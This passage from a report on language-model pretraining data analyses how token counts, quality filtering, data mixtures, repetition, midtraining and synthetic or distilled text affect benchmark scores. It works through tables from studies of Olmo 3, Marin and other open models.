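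The results on code look similar, but the evidence is weaker. Olmo 3 beats Llama 3.1 at both sizes and on the held-out programming test, but loses to Qwen in all the base-model results. Alibaba trained Qwen on more tokens and may also have used a larger share of code, so we can't tell from these scores whether the token count or the share of code made the difference.

The results are most mixed for recalled facts. On MedQA, scores rise with token counts from Olmo 3 to Qwen 3, as expected if models learn rare medical facts through repeated exposure. OLMo 2 is an exception, since it trained on fewer tokens than Olmo 3 but scored two points higher. On Jeopardy, scores don't rise with token counts. Olmo 3 7B scored 10 points below its predecessor, OLMo 2, and Qwen 3 scored almost 6 points below OLMo 2 despite training on nine times as many tokens.

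The three best models on word problems are also the three worst on trivia. Two larger models with almost equal token counts show the same trade-off. Olmo 3 32B leads Marin 32B by 12.6 points on mathematics but trails it by 5.2 points on Jeopardy and 6.1 on Natural Questions. A likely reason is that a corpus rich in mathematics, code and science leaves less room for the encyclopedic and popular text that trivia questions draw on, and a small model can store only a limited amount. If so, factual recall depends on how many training tokens contain the relevant facts, which can't be determined from any developer's total.

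Seven models from five developers are a small sample, and each comes from a single training run with its own data. The reading and trivia results would probably hold for a different set of models, because they also appear at 32 billion parameters. The medical trend is less certain, because among the larger models, the two trained on the fewest tokens, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 32B, score 53.8% and 60.8% on MedQA, a seven-point gap that can't come from their token counts.

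## How much does data quality change what a token is worth?

Olmo 3 32B and Marin 32B were trained on similar numbers of tokens but have different strengths, probably because they learned from different text. Developers say that one corpus has higher quality than another when a model trained on it reaches better test scores with the same number of tokens. To raise quality, they:

- remove duplicate documents;
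- delete spam, fragments and pages in unwanted languages with simple rules;
- score the remaining documents with a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into better and worse) and keep the top scorers;
- choose how much text to take from each source and topic.

Because the definition depends on scores, the same corpus can be excellent for one test and poor for another.

### Better for which test?

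Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model improves when its training data is chosen to match a benchmark, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They started with 24 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned web text. For each of ten benchmarks, they compared a sample of 10 million documents with the benchmark's practice questions, which are separate from its test questions. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the most similar documents and used it to pick the top 10% of the corpus. For each selection, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens.

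| Text chosen to resemble | MMLU (knowledge) | TriviaQA (trivia) | HellaSwag (plausible continuations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 |

These four models are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. The one trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scored highest of the four on HellaSwag, but on MMLU it scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

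General-purpose filters have a target too, even if nobody states it. For DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues tried out many reference texts and kept the ones that raised benchmark scores. They ended up with a classifier that picks web pages resembling two collections: answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and example conversations with an assistant. Mizrahi and colleagues compared that filter with no filter, and with their own selection for all ten benchmarks, after 1.4 trillion tokens each:

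| Test | No filter | DataComp-LM filter | Matched to the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.8 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| HellaSwag | 60.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 43.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| Average of ten tests | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |

The DataComp-LM filter raised MMLU scores by 8.5 points but did not improve scores on HellaSwag or TriviaQA. The matched selection did best on the ten target benchmarks but worse than the DataComp-LM filter on 39 others (44.2 against 46.3), so part of its lead came at the expense of other skills.

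To estimate efficiency from scores, Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models and fitted scaling laws to them. On average, unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much compute as the matched selection to reach the same score, and text from the DataComp-LM filter needed 1.8 times as much. In a second web corpus, unfiltered text needed 10.4 times as much compute as the matched selection on ARC-Easy, 5.2 times as much on MMLU and 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to. They attribute these differences to school science being concentrated in particular documents, which a filter can find, while almost any text teaches how pronouns work.

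How much a compute multiplier reduces the token count depends on whether the model's size changes. These figures assume that a developer spends extra compute on both a larger model and more text, so a 4.7-fold gain means training a model 2.2 times smaller on about 2.2 times fewer tokens. If the model keeps its size, the Chinchilla formula gives about 4.2 times fewer tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model near this budget. A reduction that large could explain most of a sixfold gap between two models of equal size, but it comes from a comparison with unfiltered text, which no leading developer trains on. Between two good filters, the compute multiplier was only 1.8 to 2.8.

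### From 152 datasets to one mixture

Marin's Datakit is one of the best-documented pipelines for building a training corpus. Held described its steps for Marin 535B, the project's most recent large run, which was in training as of September 2026.

1. The team collected 152 open datasets, which contained 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, counted with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Most of the volume came from a few organisations, including the Allen Institute, Nvidia and Hugging Face.
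2. They removed duplicates across all the datasets at once, which cut 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens.
3. They searched for benchmark answers by looking for runs of 13 words that also appear in a benchmark, and dropped every document with a match. This cut another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.
4. They sorted the rest into 40 topics, using a model that groups similar documents without being given any labels. A separate scorer put each document into one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, so that code competes only with code. Forty topics times five bands makes 200 groups.
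5. They trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the 200 groups, and tested them. A regression on the results predicts benchmark scores from the mixture, and the team used it to set the final weights.

The deduplication step removed only 8% of the tokens, probably because the organisations that released the datasets had already done most of the cleaning. Datakit's count of "tokens in" therefore leaves out whatever they had already removed. The exact matching in step 3 misses reworded benchmark questions.

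The remaining 23.1 trillion tokens were more than the 18 trillion used to train Marin 535B, so the team could have trained it without repeating any document. Held explains that some documents are worth repeating many times, while messier ones are still useful in small amounts. Dial marks two changes in the data mix on the model's loss curve, so a jump between two checkpoints may reflect a change in the text.

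### Olmo 3's filters and deliberate repeats

The Allen Institute began with the raw web, so its counts show the losses that Marin's don't. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut them down in stages:

| Stage | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 |
| After rules on spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 |
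| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 |
| Used in the final mixture | 3.15 |

The model was trained on about one page in 80. Removing repeated passages hardly changed the number of documents but cut 14% of the text, mostly menus, footers and other boilerplate.

The team then chose the proportions. Some sources shrank and others grew by repetition:

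| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Tokens in the mixture (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.68 |

To find these proportions, Ettinger and colleagues also trained many small models on random mixtures, about five for each data category. Each model had 30 million parameters and saw 3 billion tokens. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest average error, capping repeats at roughly four to seven passes. For the 24 web topics, this comes to about 120 models and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the 32-billion-parameter run. Marin also used five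 runs per group, with a thousand runs for 200 groups.

The optimised web mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software text than the natural one. On models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the average error by 0.056 bits per byte across 54 tasks, although error rose slightly on 13 of them. When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or code alone, each search produced a different mixture that improved mainly that skill. A mixture weighted towards science is consistent with Olmo 3's strength in word problems and weakness in trivia.

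Topic weights leave open which documents within a topic to use. The obvious method is to rank them by classifier score and keep the best ones until the token budget is full. Ettinger and colleagues found that including several copies of the best documents worked better. Suppose the budget is 250 billion tokens and the pool holds 1 trillion:

- A flat filter takes the top 25% once, which is 250 billion unique tokens.
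- Upsampling might take the top 5% three times (150 billion tokens) and the next 10% once (100 billion), which is 150 billion unique tokens.

Both corpora have the same training-token count, but the second has 40% less unique text. In the team's experiments with limited data, mixtures like the second scored higher. For the final corpus, they split each of the 24 topics into 20 quality tiers and chose how many copies of each tier to include, up to seven, separately for each topic. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times.

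The team deduplicated the data before repeating documents because it wanted to decide for itself which ones to repeat. It accepted that this removed a weak sign of quality, since pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average.

Repetition also limits how far a developer can favour a scarce kind of text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of target text, such as a low-resource language, with plentiful generic text. The model barely learned the target text when the mixture contained too little of it, and began to overfit when the mixture contained so much that the same examples were repeated too often.

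### What a quality classifier actually keeps

Classifiers do most of the quality ranking in these pipelines. A developer picks a small reference set of good text, trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the filtered corpus often doesn't resemble the reference set, although that resemblance is the usual explanation for why the method works.

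Researchers filtered a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens using several reference sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. With most reference sets, stricter filtering led to higher scores on ARC-Easy. But as filtering became stricter, the models' error in predicting the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. Under some strict filters, it ended higher than that of a model trained on unfiltered text. This suggests that stricter filtering did not consistently move the filtered text closer to the reference set.

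This happens because a classifier scores a page by how much more common that kind of page is in the reference set than on the web. If encyclopedia-style articles make up 20% of the reference set and 10% of the web, their ratio is 2. If worked explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web, their ratio is 10, so the classifier ranks them higher even though the articles are 20 times as common in the reference set. A strict filter therefore keeps the text that looks least like the ordinary web, which happens to help on common benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by sorting the reference set itself by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the models steadily improved on the top-scoring tenth and got much worse on the bottom tenth.

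They also tested whether more reference-style text would be better than filtered text. They trained one model on the top 20% of the web corpus, then used that large set as the reference for a second classifier and trained another model on the top 1% of its ranking. The first model reached 50.1% accuracy and the second reached 53.8%, and neither had to repeat any data. However, the second model's data was also selected much more strictly (1% against 20%), and strictness alone raised scores in the earlier experiments. The result is good evidence that a developer can improve on a "high-quality" set by filtering it again, but weaker evidence about why.

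Quality classifiers work partly by changing the subject matter of the training data. Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled web pages by topic and format and found that matching only the topic and format mix of a quality-filtered corpus recovered up to 84% of the filter's gain. Reweighting by topic and format also helped when the data had already been filtered. The baseline model, trained without an educational filter, had an average score of 51.6%. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 selection of educational web pages, raised the score to 54.2%, and reweighting FineWeb-Edu raised it to 56.2%.

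### Six years of better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, asked how much of the progress in pretraining came from better corpora and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to recent web-scale collections such as UltraFineWeb. The 2024 generation of corpora includes the 3.8 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues selected with their classifier from 240 trillion tokens of crawled text.

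They trained combinations of recipes and corpora with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and compared the models on their average score across ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Prediction error would not have worked as a measure because some corpora are easier to predict than others. At the largest budget, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Over six years, those gains average about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, since a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they are independent, they multiply to about 44-fold.

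Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models mattered less. Many improvements to architecture and training were designed to keep very large runs stable and fast, and a test with small models can't measure that benefit.

The choice of tests also favours data, because researchers developed the later corpora while checking their progress on multiple-choice benchmarks much like these ten. Mizrahi and colleagues found that data selection gave a 10.4-fold gain on one easy test and a 1.8-fold gain on another, so an average over a different set of tests could be well above or below 12. Data probably still ranks above models for knowledge questions on small models, but the size of the gap is less certain.

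The scale is also very small. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Olmo 3 32B took about 110,000 times as much compute. Under the same rule, a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency corresponds to training a model 3.5 times smaller on 3.5 times fewer tokens, so it does not mean that one token of 2025 text is worth twelve tokens of 2019 text.

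### A scaling law with a term for quality

The Chinchilla formula treats all tokens as equal. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean text and falls towards 0 as the text gets worse:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

The new exponent, g, measures how sensitive the model is to bad data, and the other symbols are the same as before. To find g for language modelling, the team took 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text and corrupted between none and half of the documents. They replaced half of the tokens in each corrupted document with random ones. Q is the share of documents left intact, so a corpus with a quarter of its documents corrupted has Q = 0.75. The team trained 63 small models, with three runs for each combination of seven quality levels and three corpus sizes.

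The fit gave b = 0.396 and g = 0.401. Subramanyam and colleagues took the low value of g, well under 1, as a sign that models are robust to moderate corruption. But b is just as low, so the model is equally insensitive to losing clean tokens. To compare the two effects, one can work out how many clean tokens a damaged corpus is worth:

equivalent clean tokens = D × Q^(g/b) = D × Q^1.01

Training on 10 billion tokens with half of the documents corrupted gives the same predicted loss as training on 5 billion clean tokens. The corrupted documents therefore contribute almost nothing, although half of their words are genuine. Their only harm is that they take up part of the training budget.

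The team ran the same kind of experiment on English-to-German translation, blanking out half the tokens in each corrupted sentence pair. The exponent g/b was about 0.69. A corpus with half its pairs corrupted was worth 62% as much as a clean one, so each corrupted pair was worth roughly a quarter of a clean pair. A blank probably does less damage than a wrong word because it doesn't teach the model anything false.

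This law assumes that quality multiplies the token count by the same factor at every scale, so a developer could always make up for text that is half as good by using twice as many tokens. The experiments test that assumption only over a limited range, because they used one model size per task and at most 10 billion tokens. Random noise is also unlike most real low-quality text, which is usually repetitive, badly formatted or off-topic. A single quality number can't reflect that a page of sports results is useless for MedQA but good for Jeopardy.

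### Do the gains shrink in larger models?

Patel and Han raise the main doubt about their result, that filtering may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so a developer must choose its text with care, but a large one may be able to absorb nearly everything and still separate the useful parts from the rest. A strict filter also leaves less text, so a long training run must repeat it many times.

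Mizrahi and colleagues saw the best filter loosen as compute grew. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best choice was to keep the top 3% of the corpus. Around 10²² it was the top 10%, and beyond 10²³ the top 30%. They fitted the rule

percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × FLOPs^0.25

which would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than Marin 535B used but within reach of a large company. This doesn't mean that such a company should train on the raw web. The corpus in this experiment held 6.3 trillion tokens, after its makers had already cleaned and deduplicated it and reworded part of it. The rule also assumes that the model grows with the compute. When they held the model's size fixed and only added tokens, the best filter loosened much more slowly.

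Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest, the DataComp-LM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for as long as training helped, repeating the data as needed, and measured their prediction error on three other text collections.

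Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training. For the smallest model, it never overtook the looser filters. Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the corpus. Strings of random letters had almost no effect on large models, and those models learned something from documents whose words were in random order. A shuffled sentence about Paris still puts "Paris" near "France". In the experiments of Subramanyam and colleagues, damaged documents were worth almost nothing, but those models were small, trained on each document once, and got damaged text in place of clean text. Mohri's large models got it in addition to clean text and trained on it many times.

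A model that often reads a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen, will learn it. But when Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to four MMLU subjects and had a language model judge them, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiment was much smaller than any real training run. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels, and no large model could learn much from that however often it repeated them. The unfiltered version also needed more training to pull ahead when there was more text. With 1 billion parameters, it overtook a moderately filtered version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated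 this trend to the whole 240-trillion-token crawl and put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOPs. At the 600 tokens per parameter they assumed, this implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on 10,000 trillion tokens. They put today's largest pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 2,000 times short of the crossover. They accept that filtering still matters when compute is scarce, which by their own estimate is the case for every model announced so far.

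Their main measure, prediction error, also puts classifier filters at a disadvantage. Nait Saada and colleagues showed that such filters raise test scores but don't always improve predictions on good text.

For current models, the practical limit on filtering is the number of repeats. The strict DataComp-LM corpus holds 3.8 trillion tokens. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the number of passes at which their models' loss was lowest:

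best number of passes ≈ 4.5 × (unique tokens / parameters)^0.51

The table applies this to four models, as if each had trained only on the strict corpus.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Passes needed | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 6 | 1.6 | about 50 |
| Marin 535B | 18 | 4.7 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 9 | 7 |

By this estimate, Olmo 3 and Marin could use a very strict filter without much loss, but the two DeepSeek models could not. The estimate is rough because it counts all parameters of the mixture-of-experts models, because it extrapolates far beyond the data for Olmo 3, and because real corpora also contain code and papers. It probably overstates how well the mixture-of-experts models would tolerate a strict filter, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that such models overfit repeated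 text faster than dense ones.

In a direct comparison, the same study found that training once on new unfiltered text was better than repeating strictly filtered text. It also suggests that a moderate filter with some repetition is probably better than either. This agrees with Olmo 3's recipe, which discards most of the web, uses the middle tiers once and repeats only the top.

Other experiments support stricter filters than Mohri's result suggests. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared repeated training on a small, dense selection of German text with training on random German text that was always new. The repeated selection stayed well ahead beyond four passes. Contrary to the size objection, its advantage was more than twice as large for the bigger model as for the one with 350 million parameters. Starting with random text and switching to the dense selection narrowed the gap but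 never closed it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) also supports filtering when it forces repeats, although Mohri and colleagues point out that its evidence comes from smaller budgets. Better training settings can also make repeats more useful. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a corpus read many times with a well-chosen batch size matched about eight times as much unique text.

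The gains from filtering seem to shrink with scale, but the studies disagree on how fast, and some gain remains at the scale of the open-checkpoint models. A developer can make up for lower-quality text with more tokens and a larger model, which takes roughly two to five times the compute on general tests and up to ten times on school science. For skills that depend on rare documents, extra bulk text may be a poor substitute because most of it doesn't contain the relevant facts.

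### Training on openly licensed text

Developers also discard text for copyright reasons unrelated to test scores. Marin accepts only datasets whose creators license them permissively or explicitly allow model training. That condition applies to the dataset but not necessarily to every page in it, because much of the text comes from Common Crawl. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built a web-scale corpus that prioritizes permissively licensed sources, and added instruction and reasoning examples.

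The Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus that EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains only openly licensed or public-domain text. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Meta used the same token counts for LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, and the Comma models' scores were broadly comparable with theirs. At this size, a model trained without most of the web's text did not need many more tokens to match Meta's 2023 models.

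However, the Comma models benefited from two more years of published training methods, which could have hidden a real loss in performance from the narrower text. Measuring the effect of the restriction would require a model of the same size and recipe trained on ordinary filtered web text.

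## What do generated text and later training stages add that the count leaves out?

Besides filtering and mixing human-written text to get more out of it, developers train on text generated by language models and save their richest data for the end of training. A few billion of these tokens can raise a benchmark score more than a trillion web tokens. The published count includes some of them without distinguishing them from other tokens, and omits the rest.

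### A hundred billion late tokens

Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3 32B's 100-billion-token midtraining stage twice with different random seeds and merged the two models. The long-document stage came after the merge.

| | After pretraining | After one midtraining run | After merging both runs | After the long-document stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.4 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 29.8 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
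| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 72.3 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Generative question answering | 76.1 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

One midtraining run added 1.8% to the token count and 18.4 points to the mathematics score. Pretraining had added 48.4 points over 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 0.9 points per 100 billion, so each midtraining token raised the score roughly 21 times as much. By the Chinchilla formula, 100 billion more ordinary pretraining tokens would lower the loss by about 0.0006, far too little for any benchmark to detect. The long-document stage then lowered the score by 8 points, although its tokens also count towards the total.

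The factor of 21 slightly overstates the effect of midtraining, because developers lower the learning rate in the last stage, which raises scores whatever the text is. Ettinger and colleagues isolated the effect of the text better in three development runs of 100 billion tokens each, changing only the mixture.

| Mixture (100 billion tokens each) | Mathematics | Code | Science and medicine | Generative question answering |
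|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 72.5 |
| Web text, mathematics, code and thinking traces | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 73.1 |

The mathematics score changed by 33 points even though the token count stayed the same. The final mixture left the model slightly weaker at mathematics and code in order to keep its other skills. It has about 19 billion tokens of mathematics, 20 billion of code, 14 billion of questions and answers, 8 billion of thinking traces (worked reasoning that ends in an answer), 6 billion of instructions and 32 billion of web pages and academic papers.

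Some of the sources target a particular test. MATH comes with 7,500 practice problems, and the team had a model write 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each one. This produced 1.14 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the pretraining total. In a short trial run, training on this set and an equal amount of web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9. The new problems aren't leaked test questions, but training on 750,000 problems that closely resemble the practice set prepares a model heavily for that test.

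The search for good midtraining data used tokens too. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources in 80 trial runs, typically of 10 billion tokens. That could be as much as 800 billion tokens, eight times the size of a midtraining run, and none of it appears in Olmo 3's count. (Most of the development work used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it cost less than the number suggests.)

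Ettinger and colleagues also scored checkpoints of other open models from before and after their late stages. K2 V2 is the successor to K2-65B.

| Model | Late tokens (billions) | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 50 | 12.7 | 40.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100 | 23.5 | 59.8 |
| Marin 8B | 1,300 | 11.2 | 40.5 |
| Marin 32B | 1,100 | 25.8 | 49.3 |
| K2 V2 70B | 2,700 | 46.1 | 72.8 |
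| Apertus 70B | 3,000 | 34.2 | 40.6 |

The gain from late tokens depends little on how many there are. Apertus gained 6 points from 3 trillion, while OLMo 2 gained 28 points from 50 billion. Before its late stage, Marin 8B had seen 11.1 trillion tokens and scored slightly lower on mathematics than OLMo 2 7B did after 4 trillion. The extra 7 trillion tokens seem not to have improved Marin's mathematics, though the two models also differed in data and learning rate.

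### Textbooks and rewritten pages

The Olmo 3 team labels about 58 of the 100 billion tokens in the model's midtraining mixture as synthetic. Five billion of those come from Flan, a collection that people built from benchmark data with templates. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model from the Russian company Yandex, names the two main kinds of synthetic text. Semi-synthetic text starts from something that exists, such as a web page that a model rewords or a known problem that a model solves. For fully synthetic text, a model writes both the task and the solution.

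Microsoft's phi models popularized training on generated text. Phi-1, a small programming model from 2023, was pretrained on about 7 billion tokens, of which just under a billion were textbook-style text generated by GPT-3.5. It solved 29% of the HumanEval programming tasks after pretraining, and 51% after further training on 180 million tokens of generated exercises. Phi-4, from December 2024, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40% of them generated and another 15% rewritten from web pages. The 4 trillion generated tokens came from only about 290 billion unique tokens, repeated almost 14 times.

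For several years nobody compared the ways of making such text side by side. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generating over a trillion tokens. For each recipe, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from rewritten text and half from original web pages rated highly for educational value. They then averaged its scores on 12 tests. The averages are low because the models are small.

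| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages with a low educational rating | 8.8 |
| Web pages with a high educational rating | 11.8 |
| DataComp-LM's filtered web pages | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

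Plain paraphrase did worse than this. Of five prompts Nvidia had used for its Nemotron data, only the one that turns pages into varied questions and answers produced data that beat the DataComp-LM text. Ettinger and colleagues had separately found the same in trial runs, where the other four Nemotron formats did worse than natural text, so they left those four out.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered. With the word-problem prompt, the average score was 15.3 for a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 14.8 for one with 27 billion. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, worked best, and its tables raised the average to 17.2. It followed instructions less well than Qwen 3 of the same size, with a complete solution in only 68% of its samples, against all of Qwen 3's. But 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs opened with the same word, and Niklaus and colleagues think this repetition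 made the text less useful. Mixing in natural text helped with every prompt. The average beat the baseline at every synthetic share from 10% to 90% and peaked between 60% and 80%.

The gains are uneven, though. The table format added 18.7 points on the SQuAD reading test but lowered the HellaSwag score. Each generated table ends with a question and its answer, which is roughly the format of a SQuAD item. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish the quality of the data from its match to a benchmark's format, and a fair part of the improvement probably comes from that match.

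SYNTH is a corpus that its makers generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that models trained only on SYNTH had the best FActScore (the share of statements in an answer that a reference source supports) of any model their size, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained their small model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0 on a different test, well below the score with filtered web text. Both results can hold because the tokens are efficient for facts in the articles, but outside those articles one SYNTH model declined to answer on about 67% of subjects, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text.

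### How much of a recent corpus is generated?

Meta reported that it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Many later developers use a great deal of generated text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented efforts, in which the data company DatologyAI generated 6.5 trillion tokens of reworded web text, about 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token mixture, about 40% of the mixture is synthetic. Arcee trained Trinity Large on a proportional sample of 17 trillion tokens, which would then include about 7 trillion synthetic ones.

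| Model | Training tokens in question (trillions) | Share generated or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 10 | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 17 | up to about 40% |
| Solar Open, midtraining only | 1.15 | about 80% |
| Olmo 3 32B, midtraining only | 0.1 | about 58% |

The Solar Open figure comes from *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean and English model. The model's midtraining stage alone used more tokens than all of LLaMA 7B's pretraining.

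For other models, the share of generated text is hard to work out, partly because developers reuse one another's corpora. Nvidia's Nemotron data make up about 70% of the corpus in *Motif 3*, and Nvidia had rephrased two trillion tokens for one of its Nemotron collections. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers also started from Nemotron web text, then generated more text with stronger open models and their own models. For either model, the share would have to include text generated by another company's models.

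### Five texts from one page

Rewriting also makes the distinction between training tokens and unique tokens unclear. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of web pages and uses a model to rewrite each page as a tutorial, a list of questions, a table and a word problem, each as long as the original. The rewrites contain 4 trillion tokens, all derived from the same pages.

| What the model trains on | Training tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens (trillions) | Source text (trillions) |
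|---|---|---|---|
| The pages, once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pages, five times | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The pages and four rewrites, once | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The pages and four rewrites, three times | 15 | 5 | 1 |

Deduplication compares wording, so it keeps all five versions. The third developer can truthfully report 5 trillion unique tokens, the same count as a developer who collected 5 trillion tokens of different pages. But a faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original page. If the page gives the length of a river, the five versions repeat that length in different contexts but teach the model nothing about other rivers.

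Rewriting the pages can still be worthwhile because it puts them in question-and-answer form. It lowers the loss little at this scale, since reading the pages five times is already equivalent to about 4.5 trillion new tokens by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. The advantage of rewriting should grow when the alternative is 20 or 50 plain passes. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) studies that situation, with as little as 0.4 billion tokens of natural text for a model that would ideally get 8 billion. It lists training tokens and effective tokens in separate columns, which other reports could also do.

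A training-token count also leaves out which model generated the synthetic text and how much compute that took. REWIRE, an earlier rewriting project, used about 352,000 hours on H100 chips to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is more than a third of the chip time used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours. At those two speeds, generating DatologyAI's 8.3 trillion tokens would take between about 250,000 and more than 7 million hours.

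### What a student's count omits

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The student's developer counts the tokens used to train the student but not the trillions used to train the teacher.

Rewriting existing text adds little that the token count leaves out. A 1-billion-parameter generator did as well as a 27-billion-parameter one, so little of the benefit can come from knowledge stored in the generator. Thinking traces add more because their value comes from reasoning that the student model couldn't yet do, and Olmo 3 Think was trained on many of them.

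| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | Amount | Models that wrote or judged the text |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining, thinking traces | 8 billion tokens | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B, Gemini, DeepSeek models and others |
| Midtraining, rewritten pages and questions | about 27 billion tokens | Mainly Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, GPT-4o mini |
| Fine-tuning on example solutions | 45 billion tokens | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 |
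| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Qwen 3 32B (preferred), Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Olmo 3 itself, with Qwen 3 32B as judge of chat answers |

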